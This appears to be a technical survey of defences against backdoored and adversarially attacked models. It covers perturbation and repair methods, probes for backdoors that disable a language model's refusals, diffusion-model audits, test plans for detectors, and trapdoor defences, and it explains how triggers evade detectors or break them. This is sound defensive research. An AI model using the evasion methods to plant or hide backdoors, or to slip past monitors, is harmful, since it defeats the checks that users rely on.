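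Brightness has no equivalent in text, but words can look out of place. ONION, a method that Qi, Chen and colleagues published in 2021, uses a separate language model, GPT-2, to find them. It relies on perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. The defender calculates the perplexity p₀ of the whole text, then removes one word at a time and recalculates. The suspicion score of word i is

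fᵢ = p₀ − pᵢ

where pᵢ is the perplexity without that word. Many attacks on text use a rare string such as "cf" as the trigger. If "The film was cf wonderful" had a perplexity of 900 and the sentence without "cf" had 120, the string would score 780. The defender deletes every word that scores above a threshold and gives the rest to the classifier.

ONION therefore repairs the text without querying the suspect model, so it works with any kind of access to that model. However, a text of 100 words takes 101 passes through GPT-2. ONION also has little to detect when a trigger reads naturally. The trigger words in the STRIP-ViTA film reviews included "radiant", which is ordinary in a film review. If the trigger is a writing style or a sentence structure, there is no single odd word to delete, and when a trigger consists of several rare words, the text is still strange after one is removed.

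RAP, which Yang, Lin and colleagues introduced in the same year, does question the model. The defender picks a rare word and adjusts only its embedding, the list of numbers by which the model represents the word. They tune it on clean texts from the class that an attacker would want to reach, such as positive reviews, until inserting the word lowers the model's probability for that class by a moderate amount. For each incoming text that the model puts in this class, they insert the word and measure

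drop = p(class | text) − p(class | text with the word)

A clean text should show roughly the drop that the defender trained for. A trigger keeps the probability high, so a triggered text shows a smaller drop. The defender flags any drop below a threshold set on clean texts. If the word normally lowers a positive review's probability by 0.2 but lowers an incoming review's by only 0.01, the incoming review is suspicious.

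The tuned word plays much the same role as the universal pattern for images. RAP needs only one extra query per text, compared with 20 for STRIP-ViTA, but the defender needs class probabilities, clean texts, permission to edit the embedding, and some idea of which class to protect. Choosing that class is easy for a spam filter, because attackers want their messages classified as legitimate. It is harder with ten complaint categories, where the defender may have to repeat the tuning for each one.

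### When the model generates text or pictures

STRIP calculates entropy over a fixed list of classes, which a chatbot doesn't have. A chatbot can word the same answer in many ways, so differences between its outputs don't necessarily mean that it is uncertain. An unchanging output doesn't prove that a trigger is present either, because a question with one correct answer should get that answer however the user phrases it. The behaviour the attacker wants may also vary with the prompt, as when a backdoor makes a chatbot comply with dangerous requests and each request produces a different text.

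One way round this is to test a single known behaviour. *Probe before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) deals with backdoors that switch off a language model's refusals. The defender adds the same harmful request, one the model normally refuses, to each incoming prompt and samples the model's replies. If the incoming prompt contains the trigger, the model becomes much more likely to answer the harmful request. The test compares the replies with those to the harmful request alone, so it needs no class probabilities. It covers only backdoors that affect refusal, so a defender worried about sabotaged code would need a different probe.

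*ConfGuard* (2025) uses the probabilities of the generated tokens instead. When a backdoor makes a language model output a fixed text, the model tends to give every token a probability close to 1 for a long stretch, and ConfGuard flags such runs. This requires no perturbation or extra query. It suits fixed outputs, though a passage memorised without any backdoor could presumably produce a similar run.

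Image generators have no classes over which to compute entropy, but a test can compare whole images instead. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Sentinel*, describe an earlier test, UFID, that perturbs the input at random and measures how consistent the generated images are. They consider that it requires too much computation for routine audits, because every check needs several complete images.

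Their own method adds no perturbation. It works on diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove a little of it at each of many steps, predicting the remaining noise as they go. The score at step t is the mean squared difference between neighbouring predictions:

TNC_t = MSE(ε_t, ε_{t−1})

On clean prompts these differences stay stable, while a trigger makes them jump at certain steps. The auditor learns the normal range from 500 clean prompts and flags any prompt whose differences fall outside it. The service provider has to hand over logs of the noise predictions but can keep the weights secret. Wang and colleagues report that average detection accuracy was 11% better than with existing defences. The provider can also use the steps where the differences jump to identify which part of the generation process to retrain, and this retraining disabled an average of 98.5% of triggered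 samples.

### Repairing the input

A flagged input still needs an answer, and rejecting it may cause harm. Repair methods try to remove the trigger and then classify what is left. Februus, by Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2020), uses the model's internals to find the region of the image that contributed most to the prediction. If that region's influence is high enough, Februus cuts it out and uses a separate generative network to paint in a plausible replacement. Doan and colleagues report that the attack success rate fell from 100% to nearly zero on four datasets. The method suits compact triggers, because a trigger that covers the whole image leaves no small region to cut out.

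Purification methods process the whole image and can work without access to the classifier. ZIP first degrades the image, for example by blurring it, which should destroy the trigger along with fine detail. A diffusion model trained on ordinary images then restores the detail. SampDetox first adds light noise to the whole image to destroy faint triggers, then adds stronger noise where the image and its denoised version differ most, since a conspicuous trigger is likely to be there. Both methods give the classifier only a reconstruction, which can lose details it needs to classify clean images correctly.

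Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) try to limit that damage in *Beyond Small Patches*. Their method, TRIM, uses a segmentation model to divide the image into regions and ignores any region covering more than a quarter of the image, since it is probably the main object or the background. TRIM erases and repaints the remaining regions one at a time, queries the classifier after each, and marks a region as suspicious if the label changes. It then repaints all the marked regions of the original image together and classifies the result. SCALE-UP, by contrast, disturbs the entire image and looks for a label that stays the same.

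The table gives average percentages across five attacks with 3×3-pixel triggers. ImageNet-10 is a set of larger photographs in ten classes. ShrinkPad is an older method that shrinks each image and pads the edges.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | CIFAR-10, ASR | ImageNet-10, clean accuracy | ImageNet-10, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.89 | 97.94 | 81.58 | 78.45 |
| ShrinkPad | 73.34 | 8.82 | 62.99 | 38.39 |
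| ZIP | 80.19 | 35.23 | 61.49 | 42.61 |
| TRIM | 85.83 | 3.77 | 76.81 | 5.06 |

ZIP's effectiveness varies widely between attacks, which its averages don't show. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the attack success rate to 3.62% for a blended trigger but left it at 88.20% for a clean-label attack. TRIM's results varied less between attacks, but it lowered clean accuracy by six percentage points.

One of the five attacks on ImageNet-10 had a success rate of only 10.46% before any defence, about what guessing would give with ten classes. Including this failed attack in the average made TRIM's improvement look smaller than it was. For the other four attacks, TRIM reduced the average success rate from 95.45% to 4.85%. In tests with larger triggers, TRIM raised average clean accuracy from 83.41% to 85.49%, which is harder to explain because TRIM erases parts of images.

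TRIM was weakest against an input-aware attack, in which the trigger differs from image to image. It reduced the attack's success rate from 98.12% to 16.34%, while clean accuracy fell from 90.56% to 86.03%. If an image contains two triggers and either is enough to produce the attacker's label, erasing only one does not change the label. TRIM also skips large regions, so it should have difficulty removing a trigger spread over the whole picture.

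A low attack success rate means only that the model rarely gives repaired images the attacker's label, not that it labels them correctly. If the model now reads a stop sign as some other wrong sign, that still counts as a successful defence.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy found that repainting took about six seconds with a diffusion model and 0.02 seconds with a simple algorithm that fills the gap from neighbouring pixels. An ImageNet-10 picture has about 50 regions to check and a CIFAR-10 picture about four. TRIM stores descriptions of regions it has already checked, so after 1,000 images it had to repaint only 28% of regions on ImageNet-10 and 10% on CIFAR-10.

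Paraphrasing is the equivalent repair for text. A second language model, which the user has to trust, rewrites the input, and the suspect model receives only the new version. Stray words usually disappear and sentence structure often changes, so paraphrasing can remove some triggers that ONION misses. A trigger that is part of the meaning, such as the name of a politician, should survive any faithful paraphrase. The user can also classify both versions and treat a changed label as a sign of a trigger, as *ParaFuzz* (2023) does.

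### Noise against a trigger in the hardware

Some backdoors have no trigger in the input. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that exploits slight differences in how graphics processors round numbers. The attacker alters a model so that one chosen image lies almost exactly on the boundary between two classes. Rounding then determines the label, so the same model classifies the image correctly on one processor and wrongly on another. The attack worked in more than 90% of attempts for most combinations of model and processor.

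Perturbation tests that look for stable labels should miss such an image, because almost any disturbance can move it across the decision boundary. TeCo would probably miss it too, because the label could change at the lowest strength of every corruption, giving a score near zero.

Adding noise to the input can disable the backdoor if the noise is large enough, and noise that large can still be too faint to see. Möller and colleagues measured noise in units in the last place (ULPs), the gap between one number the computer can represent and the next. The backdoors kept working up to about 1,000 ULPs and failed rapidly beyond that. For a pixel value between 0.5 and 1 in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 1,000 ULPs is about 0.00006, while one step of brightness in a standard image file is 0.0039, some 66 times as much.

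In the experiment, a backdoor counted as working only if the two processors gave different labels. Noise may push the image to the wrong side of the boundary on both processors, which would count as a successful defence even though the label is wrong. Noise thus removes the dependence on hardware but doesn't guarantee a correct label.

Changing the number of images processed together did not reliably disable the backdoors, because some kept working nearly every time and others almost never did. Switching to lower-precision arithmetic left 10% to 25% of them working. A single step of further training on clean data left at most 6% working, and Möller and colleagues recommend changing the model in this way over relying on incidental differences in how it is deployed.

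### What each method needs and returns

In the table, extra queries are those beyond the one prediction the user needs anyway. The count excludes preparing the method and any passes through other models.

| Method | Data | Access to the suspect model | Extra queries per input | Flags or repairs | Verdict on the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP and STRIP-ViTA | Images, text, speech | Class probabilities | 10 to 100 | Flags | None |
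| SCALE-UP | Images | Labels | 5 | Flags | None |
| TeCo | Images | Labels | Up to 75 | Flags | None |
| Universal adversarial perturbation | Images | Labels, and normally gradients for preparation | 1 | Flags | Claimed by its inventors, but a flag doesn't establish it |
| IBD-PSC | Images | Weights | 5, on altered copies of the model | Flags | None |
| ONION | Text | None beyond normal use | 0 | Repairs | None |
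| RAP | Text | Probabilities and an editable embedding | 1 | Flags | None |
| Harmful-request probe | Generated text | Sampled replies | Several | Flags | None |
| ConfGuard | Generated text | Token probabilities | 0 | Flags | None |
| UFID | Generated images | Finished images | Several | Flags | None |
| Noise-consistency test | Generated images | Logs of noise predictions | 0 | Flags, and guides retraining | A report of suspicious prompts and steps |
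| Februus | Images | Model internals | 1 | Repairs | None |
| ZIP and SampDetox | Images | None beyond normal use | 0 | Repairs | None |
| TRIM | Images | Labels | About 4 to 50 at first, fewer later | Both | None |
| Paraphrasing | Text | Labels, if used as an alarm | 0 for repair, 1 for an alarm | Either | None |
| Input noise against hardware triggers | Images | None beyond normal use | 0 | Repairs | None |

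## Testing a perturbation detector before relying on it

A user who doesn't know the trigger can't measure how many triggered inputs a detector misses on the model they plan to deploy. Instead, users usually train similar models, plant backdoors with known triggers in them, and run the detector on those models. This gives an error rate only for the kinds of trigger the user thought to include, and only on the similar models.

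### A test plan

These steps are for an image classifier. Text and speech need the same steps with different triggers.

1. Fix the detector's settings and an acceptable false rejection rate (FRR) before running any test.
2. Divide the clean data into three parts with no images in common: one to supply the perturbation, such as the pictures STRIP blends into each input, one to set the threshold, and one to measure errors.
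3. Train several backdoored models for each kind of trigger, and a clean model on the same data as a control.
4. Measure each backdoor's attack success rate (ASR) without the detector, leaving out images that already belong to the attacker's target class.
5. Run the detector on the clean test images and on copies that carry the trigger. For each model, record the FRR, the false acceptance rate (FAR), and the share of missed images on which the trigger still worked.
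6. Stamp the same triggers on images for the clean model. If the detector flags these too, it is reacting to the look of the pattern and not to a backdoor.

The first step is to choose the detector's settings, because they can change the result greatly. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy varied the settings of TRIM, which erases and repaints suspicious regions of an image. On one set of photographs, clean accuracy ranged from 24.9% to 78.5% and the remaining ASR from 3.6% to 18.1%. They chose the default limit on the size of the erased region partly by comparing the remaining ASR at each value. A user who tunes a detector this way should hold back some kinds of trigger for the final test, or that test will overstate the detector's performance.

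If a user sets the threshold and measures the FRR on the same images, the FRR will match its target automatically. With 5,000 clean images, the user might use 1,000 for blending, 2,000 for setting the threshold and 2,000 for testing. Photographs of the same person or frames from the same video should go in the same part. The user should also record the FRR for each class. In a ten-class test set of 2,000 images, an FRR of 1% means 20 false alarms, and if they are all in one class of 200 images, the FRR for that class is 10%.

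The test needs several models, because running 2,000 triggered images through one model provides evidence about only one backdoor. The following kinds of trigger would cover the main assumptions behind perturbation tests.

| Kind of trigger | Assumption it puts to the test |
|---|---|
| Small opaque patch | None in particular: this is the baseline that most detectors pass |
| Faint or transparent patch | The trigger survives the perturbation |
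| Pattern over the whole image | The trigger occupies a small region |
| Several triggers in one model, or two in one image | There is one trigger and one target class |
| Trigger that differs from image to image | The trigger still works when the rest of the image changes |
| Source-specific trigger | The trigger works on any class of image |
| Warping or rotation of the image | The trigger is a pattern added to the image |
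| Trigger with a low ASR | The model responds to the trigger reliably |

### Why AUROC is not enough

AUROC measures how well a detector ranks triggered inputs above clean ones across all thresholds. But a user runs the detector at a single threshold, usually one with a low FRR, and a detector with a high AUROC can still miss many triggered inputs there.

Suppose that clean and triggered scores both follow normal curves of the same width, with their means d standard deviations apart. Then

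AUROC = Φ(d/√2) and FAR = Φ(z − d)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z depends on the chosen FRR (2.33 for 1%, 1.64 for 5%).

| AUROC | FAR at 1% FRR | FAR at 5% FRR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 70% | 43% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.99 | 17% | 5% |
| 0.999 | 2% | 0.3% |

Real scores rarely follow such neat curves, so a user can't work out the FAR from the AUROC alone. If 90% of triggered inputs score lower than every clean input and the other 10% score exactly like clean ones, the AUROC is again 0.95, but the FAR at an FRR of 1% is about 10% instead of 50%.

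Hou and colleagues' tests of TeCo, which compares an image's resistance to different kinds of corruption, show a similar gap. On CIFAR-10, TeCo's AUROC was 0.923 for a warping trigger and 0.914 for a rotation trigger, but its F1 was 0.915 for warping and only 0.673 for rotation. F1 is a score between 0 and 1 that combines the share of flagged images that are triggered with the share of triggered images that the detector flags. AUROC is still useful for comparing detectors whose thresholds differ, but the FAR at a stated FRR is closer to what the user will experience.

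### Success on one trigger says little about the next

Researchers usually design a perturbation test around triggers that show the regularity the test measures, such as a predicted label that stays the same when the input is blended with other inputs. A low false acceptance rate (FAR) on those triggers confirms that the regularity exists but doesn't show that attackers have to produce it.

Averages hide this problem. The overall FAR is

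FAR = Σ wₖ FARₖ

where FARₖ is the rate for trigger kind k and wₖ is the share of attacks that use it. A benchmark average gives every kind the same weight. If a detector misses 0.5% of triggered inputs for six kinds and 90% for a seventh, its average FAR is 13.3%. An attacker who knows about the weakness will use the seventh kind every time, which makes the FAR 90%. The user should therefore report results separately for each kind and pay most attention to the worst.

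In 2024, Hou and colleagues compared their own detector, IBD-PSC, with three others on seven attacks. They ran the other three with default settings. The table shows AUROC on CIFAR-10, then on a 200-class subset of ImageNet, which has larger images.

| Trigger | STRIP | TeCo | SCALE-UP | IBD-PSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 0.931 / 0.840 | 0.998 / 0.978 | 0.962 / 0.967 | 1.000 / 1.000 |
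| Picture blended over the image | 0.453 / 0.799 | 0.675 / 0.958 | 0.644 / 0.531 | 0.998 / 0.989 |
| Patch adapted for physical use | 0.884 / 0.618 | 0.748 / 0.926 | 0.969 / 0.932 | 0.972 / 0.994 |
| Input-aware pattern | 0.962 / 0.528 | 0.909 / 0.927 | 0.967 / 0.322 | 0.983 / 0.994 |
| Slight warping | 0.469 / 0.563 | 0.923 / 0.903 | 0.672 / 0.563 | 0.984 / 0.967 |
| Invisible pattern, different for each image | 0.364 / 0.768 | 0.901 / 0.945 | 0.942 / 0.945 | 1.000 / 0.989 |
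| Rotation | 0.449 / 0.554 | 0.914 / 0.690 | 0.959 / 0.967 | 0.999 / 0.998 |

On CIFAR-10, STRIP did well on both kinds of patch. On four other attacks its AUROC was below 0.5, which is worse than guessing and means that triggered images tended to look less suspicious than clean ones. Blending probably destroyed patterns that were faint or spread over the image, leaving the model as unsure about those images as about clean ones. Failed triggers can't explain the low scores, since every backdoor in the table had an ASR of at least 96.6%.

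Results also changed between datasets, so a detector is best tested on data like the user's own. SCALE-UP, which brightens the image, scored 0.967 against the input-aware attack on CIFAR-10 but 0.322 on the larger photographs. STRIP's score for the same attack fell from 0.962 to 0.528. Hou and colleagues cite this attack as one that easily bypasses STRIP's assumptions, but STRIP detected it better than any other attack tested on CIFAR-10.

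On the larger photographs, STRIP and SCALE-UP have the same AUROC and F1 for warping to three decimals, which looks like a copying error. The printed CIFAR-10 average for SCALE-UP is 0.731, but its seven results average 0.874. Perhaps the printed average includes other attacks, but it makes SCALE-UP look much weaker than the individual results do. IBD-PSC's lead is too large for either problem to erase, but its inventors made the measurement, so someone else needs to confirm it.

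### Faint and unreliable triggers

In 2021, Xue and colleagues tested STRIP on deliberately faint triggers, which STRIP's blending can make unrecognisable. They were promoting a rival method that uses a universal adversarial perturbation, and they wrote their own version of STRIP for the comparison. This version caught 63.4% of triggered images on Fashion-MNIST, 74.0% on traffic signs and 96.3% on CIFAR-10.

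Detection rose with trigger strength, which was 0.15 on Fashion-MNIST, 0.2 on traffic signs and 0.5 on CIFAR-10. That fits the paper's explanation that blending obscured the faintest triggers. But the network was also different for each dataset, so trigger strength may not be the only cause.

The comparison is harder to interpret because the two methods' false alarm rates differ. STRIP wrongly flagged 32.6% of clean images on Fashion-MNIST, 11.2% on traffic signs and 10.4% on CIFAR-10, and the rival method flagged far fewer on the first two. STRIP's normal procedure sets the false alarm rate in advance, usually at a few per cent or less, so 32.6% suggests that something went wrong with the threshold or that the calibration images differed from the test images. The comparison is fairest on CIFAR-10, where the false alarm rates nearly match. STRIP missed 3.7% of triggered images there, and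 the rival missed 0.2%.

Gao and colleagues had reported much better results for their own detector, STRIP. They trained CIFAR-10 models with patches that were 50% to 90% transparent and set the FRR to 0.5%. STRIP missed 0.10% of images with the faintest, almost invisible patch and none with the others. Failed triggers could account for most of these misses, since the ASR was 99.93%. However, the safety margin shrank as the patch became fainter. At 60% transparency, every triggered image scored practically zero, but at 90% the highest score was 0.62, well above the threshold of 0.22.

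The two papers agree that STRIP caught most faint triggers on CIFAR-10. The poor results come from Fashion-MNIST and traffic signs, where Gao and colleagues did not test transparent patches. A user with another kind of data can't assume that the CIFAR-10 result will hold.

A trigger can also be easy to see but work only some of the time. *Low-ASR Backdoors* found that when attackers deliberately lowered the attack success rate (ASR), the STRIP scores of clean and triggered inputs overlapped. Tests that include only backdoors with an ASR near 100% would miss this overlap.

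It is less clear how other detectors perform. Hou and colleagues tested IBD-PSC against backdoors trained with as little as 2% poisoned data, reasoning that less poison would weaken the link between trigger and label. The AUROC stayed above 0.98 on CIFAR-10. But they made sure every attack still succeeded more than 80% of the time, so the test doesn't cover backdoors that usually fail.

### Triggers that depend on the rest of the image

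Gao and colleagues tested a source-specific trigger on CIFAR-10, although they had excluded such attacks from STRIP's threat model. The trigger was meant to make the model classify images from seven classes, including aeroplanes, cats and frogs, as "horse". It did so for 98.2% of images from those classes, but for only 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks.

Blending interferes with such a trigger because it changes the content the trigger depends on. An aeroplane with a truck blended into it may no longer look enough like an aeroplane for the trigger to work. The interference was probably mild here, since about 70% of randomly drawn blending pictures would come from the seven source classes, compared with about 10% if the attacker had chosen only one.

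Gao and colleagues found that clean and triggered images still had visibly different score distributions. A defender who already had some triggered images could use that difference, for instance by examining extremely low-scoring inputs offline. But STRIP assumes that the defender has only clean images, and they concede that it then appears ineffective against source-specific triggers.

With this kind of trigger, the tester should also stamp only images from the source classes when measuring the FAR, and report the ASR for each class. If the tester stamped the trigger on images from all nine classes other than "horse", the average ASR would be about 80%, and the backdoor would look like an ordinary one that sometimes fails.

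### Large triggers and multiple triggers

STRIP doesn't search for the trigger, so in principle the trigger's size shouldn't matter. Gao and colleagues tested this with a Hello Kitty picture that covered the whole CIFAR-10 image at 70% transparency. The attack success rate was 99.98%. The highest score of any triggered image was 0.0024 and the lowest score of any clean image was 0.0035, so a threshold between the two would have misclassified no images.

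A user with only clean images could not have found such a narrow gap. In the other CIFAR-10 tests with an FRR of 0.5%, the thresholds lay between 0.10 and 0.30. A threshold in that range would still have caught every image with the cartoon, but it would also have raised some false alarms.

This result is hard to reconcile with the AUROC of 0.453 that Hou and colleagues found for STRIP against a blended picture on the same dataset. Both groups took the attack from the same 2017 work, but Hou and colleagues used a deeper network than the small eight-layer one used by Gao and colleagues. The blending strength may also have differed. Neither group tested what caused the difference in results, so a user who expects large triggers should test STRIP against several of them on their own type of network.

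STRIP worked well in its own tests on models with multiple triggers. Gao and colleagues planted ten triggers in one CIFAR-10 model, each leading to a different class. All ten had an ASR of 100%, and at an FRR of 0.5% the highest FAR was 0.1%. In a second model, ten triggers all led to the same class, and clean and triggered scores did not overlap. But each image carried only one trigger, so these tests don't show what happens when two triggers in the same image lead to different classes. Blending could then make one trigger dominate in some copies and the other in the rest.

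Xue and colleagues also varied the transparency, size and shape of the trigger when they tested their own method. It caught at least 95.4% of triggered images in every case. But each variation required a new backdoored model and a new perturbation. They also don't give false rejection rates for these tests, so a reader can't tell whether some of the high detection rates came with more false alarms.

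### Repair methods across many attacks

In September 2026, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy compared methods that repair inputs. They were promoting TRIM and compared it with ShrinkPad, ZIP and FLARE, but not with STRIP. The table gives the percentage of attacks that still succeeded after each defence. In an all-to-all attack, the trigger sends each class to a different wrong class.

| Dataset and attack | No defence | ShrinkPad | ZIP | FLARE | TRIM |
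|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, two triggers in one image | 91.56 | 38.50 | 19.80 | 11.50 | 3.45 |
| CIFAR-10, trigger in scattered parts | 88.21 | 19.60 | 18.20 | 7.20 | 2.03 |
| CIFAR-10, input-aware trigger | 98.12 | 47.30 | 31.40 | 21.60 | 16.34 |
| CIFAR-10, blended picture, all-to-all | 83.67 | 40.10 | 4.13 | 17.80 | 8.07 |
| ImageNet-10, blended picture, one target | 99.97 | 19.50 | 88.12 | 20.03 | 6.12 |
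| ImageNet-10, visible trigger that varies between images | 91.61 | 58.90 | 41.20 | 35.60 | 5.13 |

The all-to-all row matters for anyone choosing between a repair method and STRIP. In an all-to-all attack, the attacker's label depends on the original class as well as the trigger, so blending in other pictures should change the label, and STRIP would probably miss many triggered images. TRIM works as long as erasing the trigger changes the label, which can happen whatever class the attacker wanted.

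One of ZIP's results also carried over poorly to other data. With a single target class, ZIP stopped nearly all blended-picture attacks on CIFAR-10 but few on ImageNet-10. A company that tested ZIP on small images and deployed it on larger ones would have had almost no protection against this attack.

The table also leaves out clean accuracy, which can make a defence look better than it is. Against a physical-style patch on ImageNet-10, FLARE cut the ASR from 88.64% to 6.37%, close to TRIM's 5.18%. But the model then classified only 16.33% of clean images correctly, compared with 78.37% with TRIM. Guessing among the ten classes would give 10%.

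FLARE may be the wrong kind of method for this comparison. The title of the paper that introduced it describes it as a way to purify datasets, but Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy treat it as a defence for incoming images. Its CIFAR-10 results for the blended picture are also identical under two attack goals, with 72.17% clean accuracy and 17.80% ASR. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy repeated TRIM's main tests with five random seeds but give a single figure for each rival method. The results are good evidence that TRIM handles several kinds of trigger, but weaker evidence of how far it beats the other methods.

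### Does evasion cost the attacker anything?

Evading a detector doesn't necessarily make an attack much weaker, though defenders often argue that it does. Gao and colleagues make this argument for transparent triggers, but the attack success rate (ASR) in their test fell only from 100% to 99.93%. The source-specific trigger, which STRIP can't reliably detect, succeeded on 98.2% of images from the source classes. That model's clean accuracy was 85.56%, compared with 87.23% for a model with an ordinary backdoor using the same patch. A backdoor they designed specifically to defeat STRIP's score kept an ASR of 99.95%.

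They also argue that source-specific attacks are harder to carry out in some settings. In federated learning, many participants train a shared model on their own private data, and an attacker can't alter examples of classes that only other participants hold. That is a sensible point about federated learning, but it doesn't apply to an attacker who controls all of the training.

The evasive training against SCALE-UP and TeCo described earlier further supports the argument. One backdoor became sensitive to slight noise and another lost most of its success, although a third lost only five percentage points. In all these tests, the detector's inventors also designed the attack against it. An attacker with more time or a stronger motive might find a way to evade detection that weakens the backdoor less, so the results apply only to the methods the defenders tried.

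### Combining detectors

Another reply is to run several detectors that rely on different assumptions, so that a trigger has to evade all of them. Hou and colleagues' 2024 results offer some indirect support. If a user could always pick the best of STRIP, TeCo and SCALE-UP for each attack, the AUROC would be at least 0.923 for six of the seven attacks on CIFAR-10 and at least 0.903 for all seven on the larger photographs. For the remaining CIFAR-10 attack, which uses a blended picture as the trigger, the best of the three reached only 0.675.

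The user doesn't know which detector to trust for a given input. If the user rejects every input that at least one detector flags, three detectors with an FRR of 1% each would together reject between 1% and 3% of clean inputs. To guarantee a total of at most 1%, the user would have to set each detector's FRR to about 0.33%, and each would then miss more triggered inputs.

The benefit of combining detectors depends on whether they miss the same inputs. Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of triggered images. Together they miss 1% if their errors are independent, but still 10% if they fail on the same images. A user can measure this by running both on the same triggered images and counting those that both miss, separately for each kind of trigger.

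Gao and colleagues describe STRIP as complementing other defences, but they did not test it in combination with any. The AUROCs from Hou and colleagues don't show which images each detector missed, so we can't use them to estimate how well a combination would work.

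## Trapdoors planted to catch adversarial examples

In a trapdoor defence, the model's owner alters the model in advance and then inspects each input unchanged, whereas a perturbation test usually alters each input and leaves the model alone. Shan, Wenger and colleagues designed the method in *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (2020, first posted in 2019) to catch adversarial examples, which attackers find by searching a finished model for weaknesses. They compare a trapdoor to a honeypot, a decoy that security teams leave exposed so that intruders will attack it and reveal themselves.

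The trapdoor defence assumes that the attacker may have a full copy of the model, including its weights, but not the training data or the detector.

### Building the detector

The owner does the following:

1. Choose a faint pattern for each label to protect. To protect a single label, Shan and colleagues used a square of random noise, six pixels by six, in the bottom right corner. To protect every label, they gave each one its own random set of five smaller squares scattered over the image.
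2. Train the model on clean images with their correct labels and on patterned images with the protected label.
3. Run many patterned images through the trained model, record the activations of the neurons just before the class probabilities, and average them. This average is the trapdoor's signature.
4. Measure how similar the activations of clean images are to the signature, and set a threshold from the results. For a false rejection rate (FRR) of 5%, the threshold is the 95th percentile.
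5. For each incoming image, take the label the model predicts and compare the image's activations with the signature for that label. Flag the image if the similarity is above the threshold.

In the first step, each pixel x inside a square becomes

x′ = (1 − κ)x + κδ

where δ is the pattern's value and κ is usually 0.1, so the original image still supplies 90% of the pixel. The training in the second step minimises

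ℓ(y, F(x)) + λ ℓ(y_t, F(x + Δ))

Here ℓ is the loss, F the model, y the correct label, y_t the protected label and x + Δ the patterned image. The weight λ balances the two goals. An attacker would plant a backdoor the same way, except that here the owner knows the pattern and records its effect.

The similarity measure is the cosine of the angle between two lists of activations:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

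The cosine similarity between two lists of neuron activations is 1 when the lists are proportional and 0 when no neuron is active in both. Suppose that a model has three neurons whose activations add up to the score for the protected label, and that the trapdoor's signature is (9, 1, 0). An adversarial example with activations (8, 2, 0) has a similarity of 0.99 to the signature. A clean image of the protected class might have activations (3, 4, 3), which give the same score of 10 but a similarity of 0.59. A threshold of 0.8 would separate the two images.

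### Why an attacker's search drifts towards the trapdoor

An attacker who wants a model to read a stop sign as a speed limit starts with an image of the stop sign and changes its pixels in small steps. Each step follows the direction that most reduces the model's loss for "speed limit", and the attacker keeps the total change too small to notice. Training a trapdoor into the model means that a small change lowers this loss on almost any image. Shan and colleagues picture this as a large new dip in the loss surface. The attacker's search always moves downhill, so it will probably end in the dip, at an image whose activations resemble the signature.

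Their measurements on traffic signs are consistent with this. In a model with a trapdoor, adversarial examples from six standard attacks were visibly more similar to the signature than clean images were, but there was no clear difference in a model without one.

The paper also offers two theorems. According to Theorem 1, an adversarial example gets the protected label with a probability of at least 1 − μ if two conditions hold. Adding the pattern to any input from another class must produce that label with at least the same probability, and the adversarial example's activations must have a cosine similarity close to 1 with those of the patterned input.

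Theorem 2 covers the case where the owner trained the trapdoor on one distribution of inputs and the attacker starts from another. If the probability of any event differs by at most ρ between the two distributions, the guarantee weakens to 1 − (μ + ρ). With μ at 3% and ρ at 5%, the attack would succeed at least 92% of the time.

Both theorems show that an input resembling the trapdoor will fool the model. A detector needs the converse, that inputs which fool the model will resemble the trapdoor. Shan and colleagues claim in their abstract to prove that trapdoors shape attacks in this way, but they concede that they have not proved that attackers always follow the trapdoor, so the evidence for the detector is experimental.

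### Detection rates and the cost in accuracy

The table gives the results with a trapdoor for every label and an FRR of 5%. The attack columns show the percentage of adversarial examples that the detector caught. FGSM takes one step along the gradient, and PGD takes many small ones. BPDA approximates gradients that a defence has hidden, while SPSA estimates a direction from the model's outputs. CW and Elastic Net also minimise the change to the image.

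| Dataset | Clean accuracy without and with trapdoors | FGSM | PGD | BPDA | SPSA | CW | Elastic Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 10 digits | 99.2 / 98.6 | 94.1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96.8 | 98.6 |
| GTSRB, 43 traffic signs | 97.3 / 96.3 | 98.3 | 98.1 | 97.6 | 97.2 | 95.6 | 96.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 10 kinds of object | 87.3 / 86.9 | 97.3 | 100 | 99.4 | 100 | 94.0 | 94.0 |
| YouTube Faces, 1,283 people | 99.4 / 98.8 | 94.8 | 100 | 97.5 | 96.3 | 98.7 | 98.2 |

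With a trapdoor for only one label, the lowest detection rate was 93.8%. A false rejection rate (FRR) of 5% is high for routine use. At an FRR of 2%, the lowest detection rate with all labels protected was 88.3%.

BPDA's main advantage is against defences that hide their gradients, and a trapdoored model doesn't hide them. Shan and colleagues, who call BPDA the strongest known attack, also ran it with the same settings as PGD, so the BPDA results probably add little to the PGD ones.

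The paper gives conflicting settings for anyone who wants to repeat its experiments. The text puts the ratio of patterned to clean training images at 0.1 for three of the datasets and 0.01 for the face dataset, while a table lists 0.5 for all four. Training a model with trapdoors took up to 50% longer than training an ordinary one.

Attackers might also try to remove the trapdoor. Shan and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew the full pattern and retrained a copy of the model until the pattern stopped working. The detector missed most adversarial examples built on that copy, but at most 6.7% of them fooled the deployed model. At most 3% of examples built on the original model, before the trapdoor was added, fooled it. The attacks that did break the defence left the trapdoor in place and searched for adversarial examples that avoided it.

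### Carlini's break and the amended defence

In *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, Carlini (2020) tested the baseline version, with one trapdoor per label and a fixed signature. The share of adversarial examples that the detector caught (its true positive rate) fell to 0%, even at an FRR of 10%. Its AUROC fell to 0.02, so adversarial examples almost always looked less suspicious to the detector than clean images. The attack kept its changes to the images within the original size limit. It took two and a half hours to develop, starting from a first look at the code.

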